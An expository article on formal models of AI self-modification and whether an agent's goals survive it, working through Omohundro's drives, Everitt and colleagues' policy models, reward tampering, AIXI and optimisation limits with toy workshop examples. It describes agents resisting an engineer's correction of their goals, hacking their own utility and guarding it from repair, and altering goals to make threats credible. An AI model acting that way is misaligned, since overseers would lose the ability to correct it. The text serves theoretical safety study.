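# Self-modification modelled as optimisation over policies, and whether goals survive it

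## What does it mean for a goal to survive self-modification?

Self-modification is an action by which an artificial agent changes the rule it will later act on or the goal it will later pursue. A program that rewrites its own source code does this directly. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* lists several other routes for an agent that cannot reach its own code. It might break into the platform it runs on, steer a robot to a programmer's console, manipulate its programmers into making the change, or build a new agent with the code it prefers. "Successor" therefore covers both the later version of an agent and any new agent that it builds.

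Researchers want to know whether the goal the designers gave the first agent still governs what its successors do. The answer depends on what "goal" and "govern" mean. Most theoretical work borrows its definitions from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act step by step to collect as much reward as they can over time.

### An agent that can work or idle

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give these definitions in general form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. A toy case is enough to illustrate them.

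In a simple example, the agent is a machine in a workshop. At each time step it takes one of two actions, work or idle, and then receives one of two percepts, a finished part or nothing. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. There are four possible histories after one step and sixteen after two. The agent's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible next percept, given the history and the action it has just taken. Here, it believes that working brings a part with probability 0.8 and idling with probability 0.1 (somebody else occasionally leaves one on the bench), whatever happened earlier.

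A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might face. "Always work" is a policy, and so is "work until two steps in a row bring nothing, then idle for ever". The policy space is the set of all policies an optimiser can choose from, and even here it is large. A policy for an agent that acts for only three steps must give an action for each of 21 histories (the empty one, the four after one step and the sixteen after two), so there are 2 to the power 21, or a little over two million, policies.

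The goal comes in as a utility function, which scores histories. Suppose it gives 1 when the latest percept is a finished part and 0 otherwise. Over an endless future such scores could add up without limit, so the theory multiplies utility by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each further step into the future. With a factor of 0.9, a part now counts 1, a part one step later 0.9, a part two steps later 0.81. The value function gives the expected total of these discounted scores for an agent that follows a certain policy from a certain history. For "always work" the value V is this step's expected score plus the discounted value of being in the same position one step later:

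V = 0.8 + 0.9 × V, so V = 8.

For "always idle", the same sum gives V = 0.1 + 0.9 × V, so V = 1. No policy can score more than 10, which is the total when a part is guaranteed at every step.

Saying that such an agent "wants" or "prefers" something is shorthand, and means only that the value function it uses to choose actions ranks one action above another.

### Learning leaves the policy in place

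Under these definitions, an agent can change its behaviour as it learns without modifying itself, because a policy takes the whole history as its input. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates, for each situation, how much reward each action will bring in the long run. It adjusts an entry after every reward and mostly takes the action with the highest entry. In the workshop, the table might favour idling at first and working after a few dozen parts. But the starting table, the formula for adjusting it and the rule for choosing an action from it together determine in advance how the agent will respond to any history. The agent therefore follows one policy throughout, and only the map from the present situation alone to an action changes.

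Self-modification replaces the procedure itself. If the agent overwrites the adjusting formula so that failures no longer count, it will respond to some histories differently than the original policy would have. The clearest example in the paper is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues also count as self-modification a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The definition does not require the agent to foresee the change or benefit from it.

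So an agent may learn a great deal about the world without changing its policy or its utility function. These definitions are a poorer fit for agents that start without a fixed goal because they are meant to learn it.

### Omohundro's argument

The best-known reason to expect goals to survive self-modification comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is to preserve their utility function. Omohundro (2009) explains the reasoning most plainly in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk he gave in 2008.

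The argument starts from a minimal description of intelligence: a system that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. This description applies equally to neural networks and theorem provers. Some actions alter the system's own software or hardware, and these are unusual because their effects last. A faster algorithm helps at every later step, while a mistake that subtly alters the goal keeps doing harm, judged by the system's current goal. The system therefore has reason to understand itself thoroughly before it changes anything.

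A self-modifying system can also foresee that its successors will modify themselves. Those changes will serve its present goal only if the goal is clear enough for the successors to work from, so a system whose goal is implicit in an algorithm has reason to state it explicitly. Omohundro expected the system to state its goal as a utility function, based on the expected utility theorem from economics. An agent that does not act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function can lose resources for nothing in return. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend resources travelling in circles without ever being better off.

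A system considering a change to its utility function has to judge the change by its present function. A successor with a different function would pursue different ends, which would usually score worse by the present function, so the system avoids the change. Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist tries to turn into a book burner. The altered agent would destroy its library, which is worse than neglecting it.

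In the workshop example, the agent could work now and, as part of the same action, replace its utility function with one that gives 1 whenever the latest action was to idle. Its successor would then idle for ever. That future is worth 10, the maximum possible, under the successor's function, but only 1 under the original. An agent that judges by the original function therefore values the swap at 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 and carrying on at 8, so it doesn't make the swap.

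Omohundro expected such systems to harden their hardware, store copies of the function in several places, and use error-correcting codes and cryptographic checks against tampering. He also expected them to take special care during self-modification, when an unwanted change can slip in with the intended ones (Omohundro 2024, a Polish translation of the 2008 paper).

Omohundro also admitted exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function has to be physically stored somewhere. A function might refer to its own storage. If it scores the total time for which the stored function equals zero, for instance, the agent can satisfy it by overwriting it. Storage might also be so scarce that the agent benefits from deleting a part of the function that will probably never matter. Omohundro thought both cases unlikely in practice. He was more interested in a case he credited to Carl Shulman, in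 which an opponent can inspect the agent's function. If the agent adds a term that values retribution even when retribution harms the agent, and then shows the opponent the result, its threat becomes credible and it may never have to carry it out. Haggstrom (2020), with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, later widened this exception. They proposed that an artificial general intelligence might have an instrumental drive to modify its utility function so that it could bargain, promise, cooperate and resist blackmail more effectively, in situations that would not be unusual in a world with other powerful agents.

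### The early dispute and the missing premises

Omohundro's paper met objections from the start, mostly to its alarming conclusions about how such systems would treat people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, report that Mark Waser claimed in the same year as Omohundro's paper that ethics is "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", meaning a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points. Waser argued that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are useful for nearly any goal. J. Storrs Hall had made a similar argument from the gains of trade. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, accepted more of the framework but argued that an AI unsure of winning a conflict with humanity would have less motive to start one.

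None of this bears very directly on Omohundro's step about utility functions. An agent that wants paperclips and trades honestly because trade brings more paperclips has kept its goal. Omohundro's step would fail if the attractor were strong enough to change what agents finally want, but the usefulness of cooperation alone does not show that it is, except where an agent can gain others' trust only by really altering its utility function, a case that Shulman's exception also covers. Waser did not rely on the attractor alone, and in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* also asked for moral emotions that a machine could no more modify in itself than humans can. Omohundro had already argued that a system with a built-in revulsion against editing its own code could get around it by building a proxy to do the forbidden computations, or by adding an interpreted layer on top of the code and editing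 that.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh make a more searching criticism in *AI prediction case study 5*. They considered it nearly certain that an AI of generic design could develop the drives, but said that the claim that it very likely would rests on assumptions Omohundro's paper never defends. One is that an agent without a utility function will want to acquire one. Such an agent might reasonably fear that the conversion would lose values it could not later recover. By Omohundro's own reasoning, an agent that wants to keep its goal may therefore refuse to restate it as a utility function, which undermines an earlier step of his argument. The objection seems right, and it limits the argument to agents that already choose by a utility function.

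The reasoning about those agents was still informal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares described the arguments up to 2016 as purely philosophical, and their own model of resource gathering holds the agent's utility function constant. Everitt and colleagues did model changes to the utility function, and their definitions make explicit several premises that Omohundro left unstated.

The most important requirement is that the agent score the whole future by the utility function it has when it chooses. If it instead scores each later step by whatever function will then be in force, the workshop agent will take the swap, because from the next step on the idler's future is worth 10 by the idler's function and the worker's future is worth only 8 by the worker's. The agent must also predict that its successor will choose the later actions, using the successor's policy. Finally, it must know which of its actions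 modify it, and how. Everitt and colleagues assume that it does, and name relaxing this assumption as an important next step.

Other premises rule out Omohundro's exceptions. In Everitt and colleagues' model, neither the belief nor the utility function depends on past modifications, so a utility function cannot refer to its own storage and an opponent cannot respond to what the agent has stored. Policies and utility functions take no resources to store or run, so the agent has no motive to delete part of one. The agent also chooses without error. On these premises, the informal argument becomes a theorem about perfect optimisers.

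### Three readings of "survival"

"The goal survives" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the agent's stored utility function has not changed. It can mean that the successors' behaviour still scores well by the original function, whatever function they store. Or it can mean that the agent does not want to change its later selves.

An agent can behave badly even if its utility function stays intact. Suppose the workshop agent has a faulty value function, which assumes that the present policy will choose every later action no matter what the agent installs. The agent then calculates a value of 8 for both "work, and keep the present policy" and "work, and install always idle", so it may take either action. If it installs the idle policy, the true value of its future drops to 1.7, although its utility function has not changed. Everitt and colleagues call this type of agent ignorant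 and prove that its performance after such a change can be arbitrarily bad.

Good behaviour does not require an intact utility function either. Suppose the agent replaces "1 for a finished part" with "1 for having just worked". The successor places no value on parts, but it works at every step and earns the full 8 by the original function. Everitt and colleagues generalise this to any policy in the ordinary setting without self-modification. They construct a utility function that gives maximum utility exactly when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes, which makes the policy optimal for that function. If the original policy would stop working after a long run of failures, the constructed function rewards stopping at that point too. Omohundro's paper has a more practical example, in which a chess robot builds a helper to look for better sorting algorithms. The helper's utility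 function covers only sorting, so the robot must choose it carefully to ensure that the helper's work still serves the chess.

"Goal preservation" means good behaviour as judged by the agent's original utility function. This sense matters most to anyone who depends on what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues measure it as the expected discounted utility of the agent's whole future under the original function, given the choices each successor would actually make. They acknowledge assuming that the original function captures what the designers want.

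Having no wish to change is a separate property. Researchers say that a feature of an agent "tiles" when the agent does not want to change that feature in its later selves, so that it repeats from one to the next like a pattern on a floor. The feature has to be specified, because an agent may want to replace its slow code with faster code but not want to change its utility function. Tiling also doesn't show that the feature was there from the start. If the workshop agent somehow becomes an idler, it will value idling for ever at 10. It will value idling now and letting an engineer restore the old function at only 1, for the present step, because the idler's function assigns no value to a worker's future. It will therefore resist the engineer and keep its new goal, for the same reason that Omohundro's agent keeps its old one.

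## How is self-modification written down as a choice among policies?

In the workshop example, the agent could work and replace its utility function in a single action. Everitt and colleagues make this idea formal by giving every action two parts:

action = (world action, name of the next policy)

The world action is what the agent does to its surroundings, such as working or idling. The name identifies the policy that will determine the agent's next action. A map, written ι (iota), assigns a policy to each name. Any labels could serve as names, but Everitt and colleagues suggest computer programs as a natural choice, with an interpreter (the software that runs them) as the map.

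For every history, a policy in this model outputs both the action the agent takes now and the name of the policy that will act next. A policy that always outputs its own name never modifies the agent. If only one name exists, the agent can never change its policy, and the model reduces to the ordinary one without self-modification.

### Three steps in the workshop

Suppose the workshop agent can choose among three names.

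| Name | What the policy gives |
|---|---|
| Steady | Always work, and name Steady |
| Idler | Always idle, and name Idler |
| Quitter | Always work; name Idler if the latest percept was nothing, and Quitter otherwise |

The agent starts with Quitter. At step 1 the history is empty, so Quitter gives (work, Quitter). The work fails and the percept is nothing.

At step 2 Quitter is still in force. The latest percept was nothing, so Quitter gives (work, Idler). This time the work brings a part.

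At step 3 Idler is in force and gives (idle, Idler). Nobody leaves a part on the bench, so the percept is nothing again. The history now reads:

work, Quitter, nothing; work, Idler, part; idle, Idler, nothing.

In each step, the agent names its next policy before it receives the percept that follows its world action. The part at step 2 would have kept Quitter in force, but it arrives after the agent has named Idler.

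### Predicting with the new policy or the old one

To value a policy, an agent needs a probability for every possible history. Its belief gives the probabilities of percepts, but the agent also needs a rule for what picks the later actions. Everitt and colleagues define two probability measures, or ways of assigning probabilities to histories, which differ only in that rule.

Under the realistic measure, each action comes from the policy in force at that step. The three-step history above then has probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144, where the factors are the probabilities that the work fails, that the work succeeds, and that idling brings nothing.

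Under the ignorant measure, which the ignorant agents described earlier use, every action comes from the first policy, here Quitter. The latest percept before step 3 was a part, so Quitter gives (work, Quitter) at that step. The history above, in which the agent idles at step 3, therefore has probability 0 under this measure. A history in which the agent installs Idler but still works at the next step and gets a part has probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128.

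This makes a large difference to Quitter's value. Under the ignorant measure Quitter works for ever, so its value is 8, the same as Steady's. Under the realistic measure, a failure means that the agent works once more and then idles for ever, which is worth 1.7, as calculated earlier. A success puts the agent back where it started. If G is Quitter's realistic value at the start, then

G = 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × G) + 0.2 × 0.9 × 1.7, so G = 3.95.

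An agent that plans with the ignorant measure has no reason to prefer Steady to Quitter, although Quitter is worth less than half as much. The two measures agree on any policy that always names itself, because the agent then keeps its first policy.

Everitt and colleagues expect the mistake of planning with the ignorant measure mostly in agents whose designers assumed that actions could never affect the agent itself. But they point out that an agent with an accurate model of self-modification could still plan with that measure, if that is what its designers told it to maximise.

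*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the distinction to agents whose reward function may change while they run, calling the two kinds "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring". TI stands for time-inconsistency, which arises when an agent's later choices undo its earlier plans. The paper cites analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which updates its table of action values as if the agent will next take the action the table ranks best, may naturally be TI-ignoring. Some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that updates its table using the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally be TI-considering.

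### Why policies need names

Everitt and colleagues show that a simpler formulation, in which the agent chooses its next policy directly instead of by name, leads to a contradiction.

If agents chose policies directly, histories would record policies. There would then be at least one history for every policy, namely one in which the agent has just chosen it. A policy must give an action for each of these histories, and it always has at least two actions to choose from. So the number of policies would satisfy

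number of policies ≥ 2 to the power (number of policies).

No number satisfies this, because 2 to the power n is always greater than n. Georg Cantor proved that the same holds for infinite sets, so an infinite set of policies does not satisfy it either.

Names remove the contradiction, but they leave some policies without a name. We can construct one for the workshop from the three histories in which the agent has worked once, chosen one of the three names and received a part. After each of these histories, the new policy does the opposite of what the policy named in it would do. Steady would work after the history that records Steady, and Quitter would work after the history that records Quitter, so the new policy idles after both. Idler would idle after the history that records Idler, so the new policy works after that one. The new policy therefore differs from each named policy on at least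 one history, and none of the three names refers to it. Giving it a fourth name creates further histories, and the same method then produces another policy without a name.

The unnamed policies far outnumber the named ones, and the gap grows with each added name. With a single name, a workshop agent that acts for three steps has the 2 to the power 21 policies counted earlier. With two names, it has four possible actions and 73 possible histories, so it has 4 to the power 73 policies, a number with 44 digits. With three names, the number has 123 digits.

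If the names are programs, every computable policy has a name and only uncomputable policies are out of reach, which makes the gap look less arbitrary. The agent's first policy still matters, because if it has no name, the agent cannot keep it. Whatever the agent does, some other policy will choose its second action. Everitt and colleagues' main theorem avoids this case by starting from a policy that has a name.

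The contradiction also depends on histories that record policies. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had already let each policy give an action and the next policy directly, but its histories contain only actions and observations, so the counting argument does not apply to them.

### Choosing the next utility function

In Everitt and colleagues' second model, the agent picks a utility function instead of a name:

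action = (world action, next utility function)

From the next step on, the agent follows a policy that is optimal for the new utility function. In this notation, the workshop agent's swap is the pair of the action "work" and the utility function "1 whenever the latest action was to idle". This model needs no separate names for utility functions because they score only world actions and percepts. If they also had to score histories that contain utility functions, the set of utility functions would have to be larger than itself.

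The second model is nearly a special case of the first, because a utility function can serve as the name of a policy that is optimal for it. The agent can then install only policies that are optimal for some utility function. This sounds like a serious restriction, but it excludes very little. Any policy π that gives world actions is optimal for the function, described earlier, that rewards only agreement with it:

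u(history) = 1 if the latest action is the one π gives, and 0 otherwise.

A successor that can modify itself might replace this function again. But if it judges the future by its current function, it gains nothing by doing so, because it already gets 1 at every step by following π.

The reduction loses some information about what happened to the agent, because every successor in the second model is a perfect optimiser of its own utility function. If a Mars rover hits a rock and then drives in circles, the model can represent it only as a rover that is very good at pursuing the goal of driving in circles. The model gets the behaviour right but represents a fault as a change of goal. A utility function can also fail to determine a single policy. If it assigns 1 to every history, every policy is optimal for it, and the map's choice among them is arbitrary.

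The reduction also requires the agent to judge the future by its present utility function. If it instead judges each later step by the function in force at that step, the two models are not equivalent, because installing a new function changes both the agent's behaviour and how the future is scored, while installing a new policy changes only the behaviour.

### Beliefs and utilities that ignore past changes

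Both models assume what Everitt and colleagues call modification independence. Deleting the names or utility functions from a history leaves its world history, which contains only world actions and percepts. Modification independence requires the belief and every utility function to treat two histories alike whenever their world histories match. For example, "work, Quitter, nothing" and "work, Steady, nothing" have the same world history, so if the agent works next, a part must have the same probability after both. Policies may still respond to the names, as the unnamed policy built above does.

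This assumption connects self-modification to ordinary reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy in their model has a counterpart in the model without self-modification. The counterpart gives every world history the same probability as the original does, and its value equals the value that the original has under the realistic measure. Quitter's counterpart is the ordinary policy "work until a step brings nothing, work once more, then idle for ever", and its value is also 3.95. The counterpart exists because the modifications follow fixed rules. Anyone who knows that the agent started with Quitter can work out from a world history which policy is in force at each point, so a single ordinary policy can do this too.

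The ability to self-modify therefore gives an agent no advantage in this model. A sequence of modifications can at most match the best ordinary policy, and it can do worse. In the workshop, the best possible value is 8 with or without self-modification.

The result also makes the missing names less worrying. Everitt and colleagues show how to add a name for an optimal policy if the model lacks one. They take the best ordinary policy and add a new name for a policy that always gives the same world action as the ordinary one, together with its own name. No policy in the enlarged model has a higher value. But this policy need not be computable, so even if all the other names are programs, the new one may stand for a policy that no program can carry out.

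Everitt and colleagues advise against dropping modification independence and relying on a utility function that punishes every self-modification. Some changes are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the code faster and leaves behaviour almost the same, and it may be hard to write a function that permits only those changes. They call the matching assumption about beliefs mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals are somewhat protected from the environment.

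That protection matters more than the word "technical" suggests. If a supplier could read the name installed on the workshop agent and left a part at every step for any machine running Idler, the agent's belief would have to depend on the name. By its original utility function, the agent could then expect 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8 from working once and installing Idler, compared with 8 from working for ever. Self-modification would therefore achieve more than any policy in the ordinary model can.

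*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* divides modification independence into three conditions on the agent's stored reward function, which plays the part of the utility function here:

- The stored function must be private, meaning that it has no direct effect on the world. This fails if the agent changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate.
- It must carry no information about how the world will change. This fails if, for example, a user's reaction to a new function would tell the agent something useful.
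- Rewards must depend on the state of the world and not on which function the agent stores. Omohundro's function that scores its own storage breaks this condition.

The paper acknowledges that in many settings the conditions will not fully hold, and recommends judging case by case how much this matters. The privacy condition seems the most likely to fail, because if developers read an agent's code and treat the agent differently as a result, the code directly affects the agent's percepts.

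*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes a similar assumption for agents built on language models. In its formal setting, the language model stays fixed while the agent rewrites its own prompts, tools and code, and users' tasks come from the same distribution however the agent has modified itself. This is stricter than modification independence in one respect, because it also prevents users from responding to what the agent has done, whereas Everitt and colleagues allow percepts to depend on past world actions. Separate analyses in the 2026 paper cover tasks that drift over time or respond to the agent.

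### What the model leaves out

In Everitt and colleagues' model, running a policy takes no time or memory, so a fast program and a slow program that give the same actions count as the same policy and have the same value. This removes the most obvious reason to self-modify, which is to think faster. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) account for these resources by requiring a policy to produce both its action and its successor within fixed limits of time and memory.

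In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent also knows exactly which policy each name stands for, so choosing a name always puts the intended policy into force. In practice, however, an agent that edits its own code usually has to judge the result from limited evidence. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass. Passing those tests does not guarantee that the program will work on other inputs.

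In the formal model of Everitt and colleagues, nobody but the agent itself can modify it. Their example of a chess-playing agent does allow for outside modification, though. The agent finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 for ever, after which, they write, it need only make sure that nobody changes the function back. For a formal model in which others can modify the agent, they refer readers to Orseau and Ring. In one version of that model, the agent only proposes its next policy, and the environment determines which policy it gets.

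At any step, the model lets the agent make any modification that has a name, which is more freedom than a real agent would have. Everitt and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that if an agent with every opportunity to modify itself makes no harmful changes, an agent with fewer opportunities won't either. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, adopt the same model for the same reason. They add that an agent with limited ability to modify itself may still achieve almost any change over a longer time if its surroundings are complex enough.

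The argument seems sound as long as the agent can always choose to stay as it is. The model guarantees this by letting the agent combine any world action with any name. Tětek and colleagues describe modifications as orthogonal to actions in the environment. In reality, the two aren't always independent. A rover that drives into a rock, for example, cannot choose to keep its computer intact. Suppose that in the workshop a single step of work wears the machine out, so that the agent follows Idler from then on. The agent can now choose (work, Idler) but not (work, Steady). Working at once is worth 1.7, and waiting before working is worth less, so a perfectly rational agent works once and becomes an idler, which ends its good behaviour.

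## What would an omniscient optimiser need?

The models so far describe which policies an agent can install, but not how it finds a good one. The simplest assumption is that the agent is an omniscient optimiser, which knows the exact value of every policy and picks the best. Everitt and colleagues defend this kind of idealisation by arguing that it sets aside the details of particular designs, and that agents may approach perfect rationality as they become more intelligent.

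To pick the best policy in the whole policy space, an agent would need:

- a belief that gives probabilities for the next percept after every history, in every environment it might face
- a utility function that stays fixed while it compares policies
- a way to represent the best policy, so that it can put that policy into force
- the exact value of every policy
- correct predictions of its own later choices
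- a proof that a best policy exists.

### Knowing the world and knowing what follows

Nothing on this list requires the agent to know what its surroundings are like. Suppose the workshop agent could be in either of two workshops, which it considers equally likely. In the first, working brings a part with probability 0.8 and idling with probability 0.1, as before. In the second, these probabilities are swapped. "Always work" is worth 8 in the first workshop and 1 in the second, so its expected value is 4.5. "Always idle" has the same expected value. A better policy is to work once, then work for ever if a part arrives and idle for ever if it doesn't. This is worth 6.74 in the first workshop and 6.67 in the second, or about 6.7 on average. A policy that keeps revising its guess does better still. An omniscient optimiser would know all these values exactly without knowing which workshop it was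 in.

Logical omniscience is the ability to know every logical consequence of one's beliefs instantly. An agent can know its world completely and still lack this ability. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of chess, which has known rules and about 10 to the power 44 positions. Working backwards from the final positions would determine the right move in every position, but no computer could finish the calculation. Some theories therefore drop the assumption of logical omniscience and let agents be uncertain about calculations they have not completed.

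An optimiser can even do without probabilities for the environments. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, compare agents by their losses. An agent's loss in an environment is the gap between its score there and the best score that any agent in the family could get there. The "Gödel agent" is the one whose largest loss is smallest. With the two workshops, "always work" has a largest loss of 7, while the policy that works once and then commits has a largest loss of 1.33. The optimiser needs as much logical omniscience as before, because it must still know how every agent would score in every environment.

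Logical omniscience doesn't correct a bad belief either. Everitt and colleagues point out that an expected utility maximiser may explore too little to discover that its model of the world is wrong. Its policy may then perform poorly even though it is optimal given the agent's beliefs.

### The size of the search

The earlier count of over two million policies for three steps included choices that could never matter. A policy that works at the first step will never face a history that begins with idling, yet the definition requires it to include an action for that history. If we treat policies that differ only on such unreachable histories as the same, a policy needs just one action for each sequence of percepts. That means one choice at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, for a total of seven choices and 2^7, or 128, policies.

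| Steps | Choices in one policy | Number of policies | Action-percept sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 64 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 | 1,048,576 |

No computer could compare the ten-step policies one by one. Backward induction avoids this by starting at the last step. For each history the agent might have by then, it compares the two actions and records the value of the better one. It then moves back one step and does the same, with each action's value now being its expected immediate score plus the discounted value already recorded for what follows. It repeats this until it reaches the first step.

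In the original workshop with three steps to go, backward induction starts at the last step, where working is worth 0.8. At the second step, it is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52, and at the first, 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.52 = 2.168. For ten steps and a belief that may depend on the whole history, backward induction has to cover about a million action-percept sequences, which a computer can do easily. The method works because the best choice after one history does not depend on what the agent would have done after another.

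The work still grows by a factor of four with each step. In the workshop, whatever happens after the first 50 steps can change the total by at most 0.9^50 × 10, or about 0.05. An agent could therefore guarantee a plan within 0.05 of the best by looking 50 steps ahead, but it would have to consider about 10^30 sequences. Shortcuts exist when many histories are equivalent, as they all are in the workshop, where the chance of a part depends only on the current action. An agent with an unrestricted belief can't assume this.

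Representing the result can be just as hard. "Always work" describes 1,023 choices in two words, but most ten-step policies have no such summary, because there are far more policies than short descriptions. Fewer than one policy in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than a plain list of its choices.

Self-modification enlarges the search further because each action also names the next policy. With three names, the workshop agent has six actions instead of two, and the number of ten-step sequences rises from about a million to about 62 billion. If every computer program is a name, there are infinitely many actions to compare at the first step. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an omniscient optimiser can avoid this larger search because self-modification never beats the best ordinary policy. It can search over world actions alone, then install a policy that carries out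 the result and always names itself.

### Predicting later choices

Backward induction assumes that the agent will later make the choices the calculation assigns to it. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows what can go wrong when an agent whose goal changes with age plans as if the goal were fixed.

In their example, the agent at step 1 multiplies the rewards of steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it multiplies the rewards of steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. At step 1 it can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, which is worth 8 by its first weights. Or it can take 1 and then choose at step 2 between a reward of 3 with nothing afterwards and a reward of 1 followed by 3. Including the initial 1, these two paths are worth 5 and 9 by the first weights. An agent that expects to follow its own plan therefore takes the 1 and aims for the path worth 9. But at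 step 2 the immediate 3 is worth 9 by the new weights and waiting is worth only 6, so it takes the 3 and ends up with 5 by the first weights. An agent that predicts its later choice correctly takes the 4 at step 1.

The error can also repeat forever. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward at any step. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the next two steps always prefers to wait one more step and then collect. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it never collects the reward.

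A constant discount factor prevents these reversals. Extending a result of the economist Robert Strotz, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no other scheme does so if the weights depend only on how far away a reward is. This is a good reason to use one, but an agent that does still needs self-prediction. The workshop agent has a constant discount factor and still misjudges Quitter if it assumes that its first policy will make all its later choices.

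### Whether a best policy exists

If the agent acts for a limited number of steps, it has finitely many distinct policies, so one of them must be at least as good as the rest. An agent that acts for ever has infinitely many, and there may be no best one. Suppose the agent with the growing reward doesn't discount. The reward gets closer to 1 the longer the agent waits but never reaches it, so every policy that collects the reward is worse than another that collects it later, and a policy that waits for ever gets nothing.

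With a discount factor of 0.9, the same choice has a best answer, which is for the agent to wait two steps. Collecting at once is worth 0.5, after one step 0.6, after two steps 0.6075 and after three 0.5832.

Lattimore and Hutter's proof that discounting guarantees a best policy in general uses two facts. First, when the sets of actions and percepts are finite, there are only finitely many ways to fill in a policy's first n steps, for any n. So any infinite sequence of policies contains a subsequence whose members agree for more and more steps, and which therefore converges to a single policy. Second, policies that agree for a long time have nearly equal values, because discounting shrinks the rewards that come after they diverge.

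There is a sequence of policies whose values approach the upper limit. Some of these policies converge to a limiting policy, and later ones agree with it for as long as we like. The limiting policy's value therefore equals the upper limit, which makes it optimal. Such a policy exists because the policy space is compact and the value function is continuous, and a continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum.

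*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same conditions for a best deterministic policy: bounded rewards, finite sets of actions and percepts, and discount weights with a finite sum. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) gives a computer-checked proof for a simpler class of problems, in which the environment has finitely many states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The main difficulty in the proof is showing that a single policy is best from every starting state.

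The first step of Lattimore and Hutter's argument fails when there are infinitely many policy names. Suppose the workshop agent's only names are Work-1, Work-2, Work-3, ..., where Work-n works for the first n steps, then idles forever, and always names itself. Its value is 8 − 7 × 0.9^n, so each policy is better than the one before, and none reaches 8. In their appendix, Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by applying a later version of the compactness argument only to world actions, of which there are finitely many. This yields a best ordinary policy, which they then name as described earlier, and in this example the missing name is Steady.

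The score of an endless future can also be kept finite without discounting. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest scoring some agents by the probability that they avoid a disastrous state for ever, which can't exceed 1. For example, they calculate that an insurer with starting capital of 1, premiums of 0.2 per unit of time and an average claim of 0.2 every two units has a 96% chance of never going bankrupt. But if there are infinitely many agents to choose from, their argument guarantees only that some agent comes as close as desired to the best possible result, not that any agent reaches it.

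### AIXI

The best-known attempt to describe an omniscient optimiser for unknown worlds is AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Its belief covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Before it has seen anything, each program gets the weight

weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits).

A program ten bits longer than another therefore counts about a thousandth as much, which favours simple explanations. This weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. After each percept, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced something else. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs, planning over all its future actions and percepts up to the end of a fixed lifespan. Zimmermann and colleagues quote Hutter's remark that the lifespan is the model's only significant arbitrary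 choice.

AIXI assumes logical omniscience. To find the probability that the next percept is a part, it must add up the weights of all programs that reproduce the history so far and then output "part". Some programs will not yet have produced any output, and no algorithm can always tell whether such a program is slow or will run for ever. A computer could improve its estimate by running more programs for longer, but in general it could never determine how much of the undecided weight belonged to programs that would eventually produce output. AIXI is therefore a definition, not an algorithm. However, Zimmermann and colleagues point to work that outlines a computable form of universal induction for agents and environments that run on the same clock, instead of each pausing while the other computes.

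AIXI's hypotheses also exclude AIXI itself, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. Self-AIXI, a later variant, replaces part of the planning with predictions of the agent's own behaviour.

### Rice's theorem

The difficulty is more general than AIXI's unusually broad belief. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for every program or for none. "Behaviour" here means a program's output for each input. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

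The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose we had an algorithm that could check, for any program, whether it outputs "work" after every history in the workshop. We could take any program M and build a new one that first runs M and, if M stops, outputs "work" whatever the history. If M stops, the new program always outputs "work". If M runs for ever, the new program never outputs an action. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether any M stops, which contradicts Turing's result, so no such checker exists.

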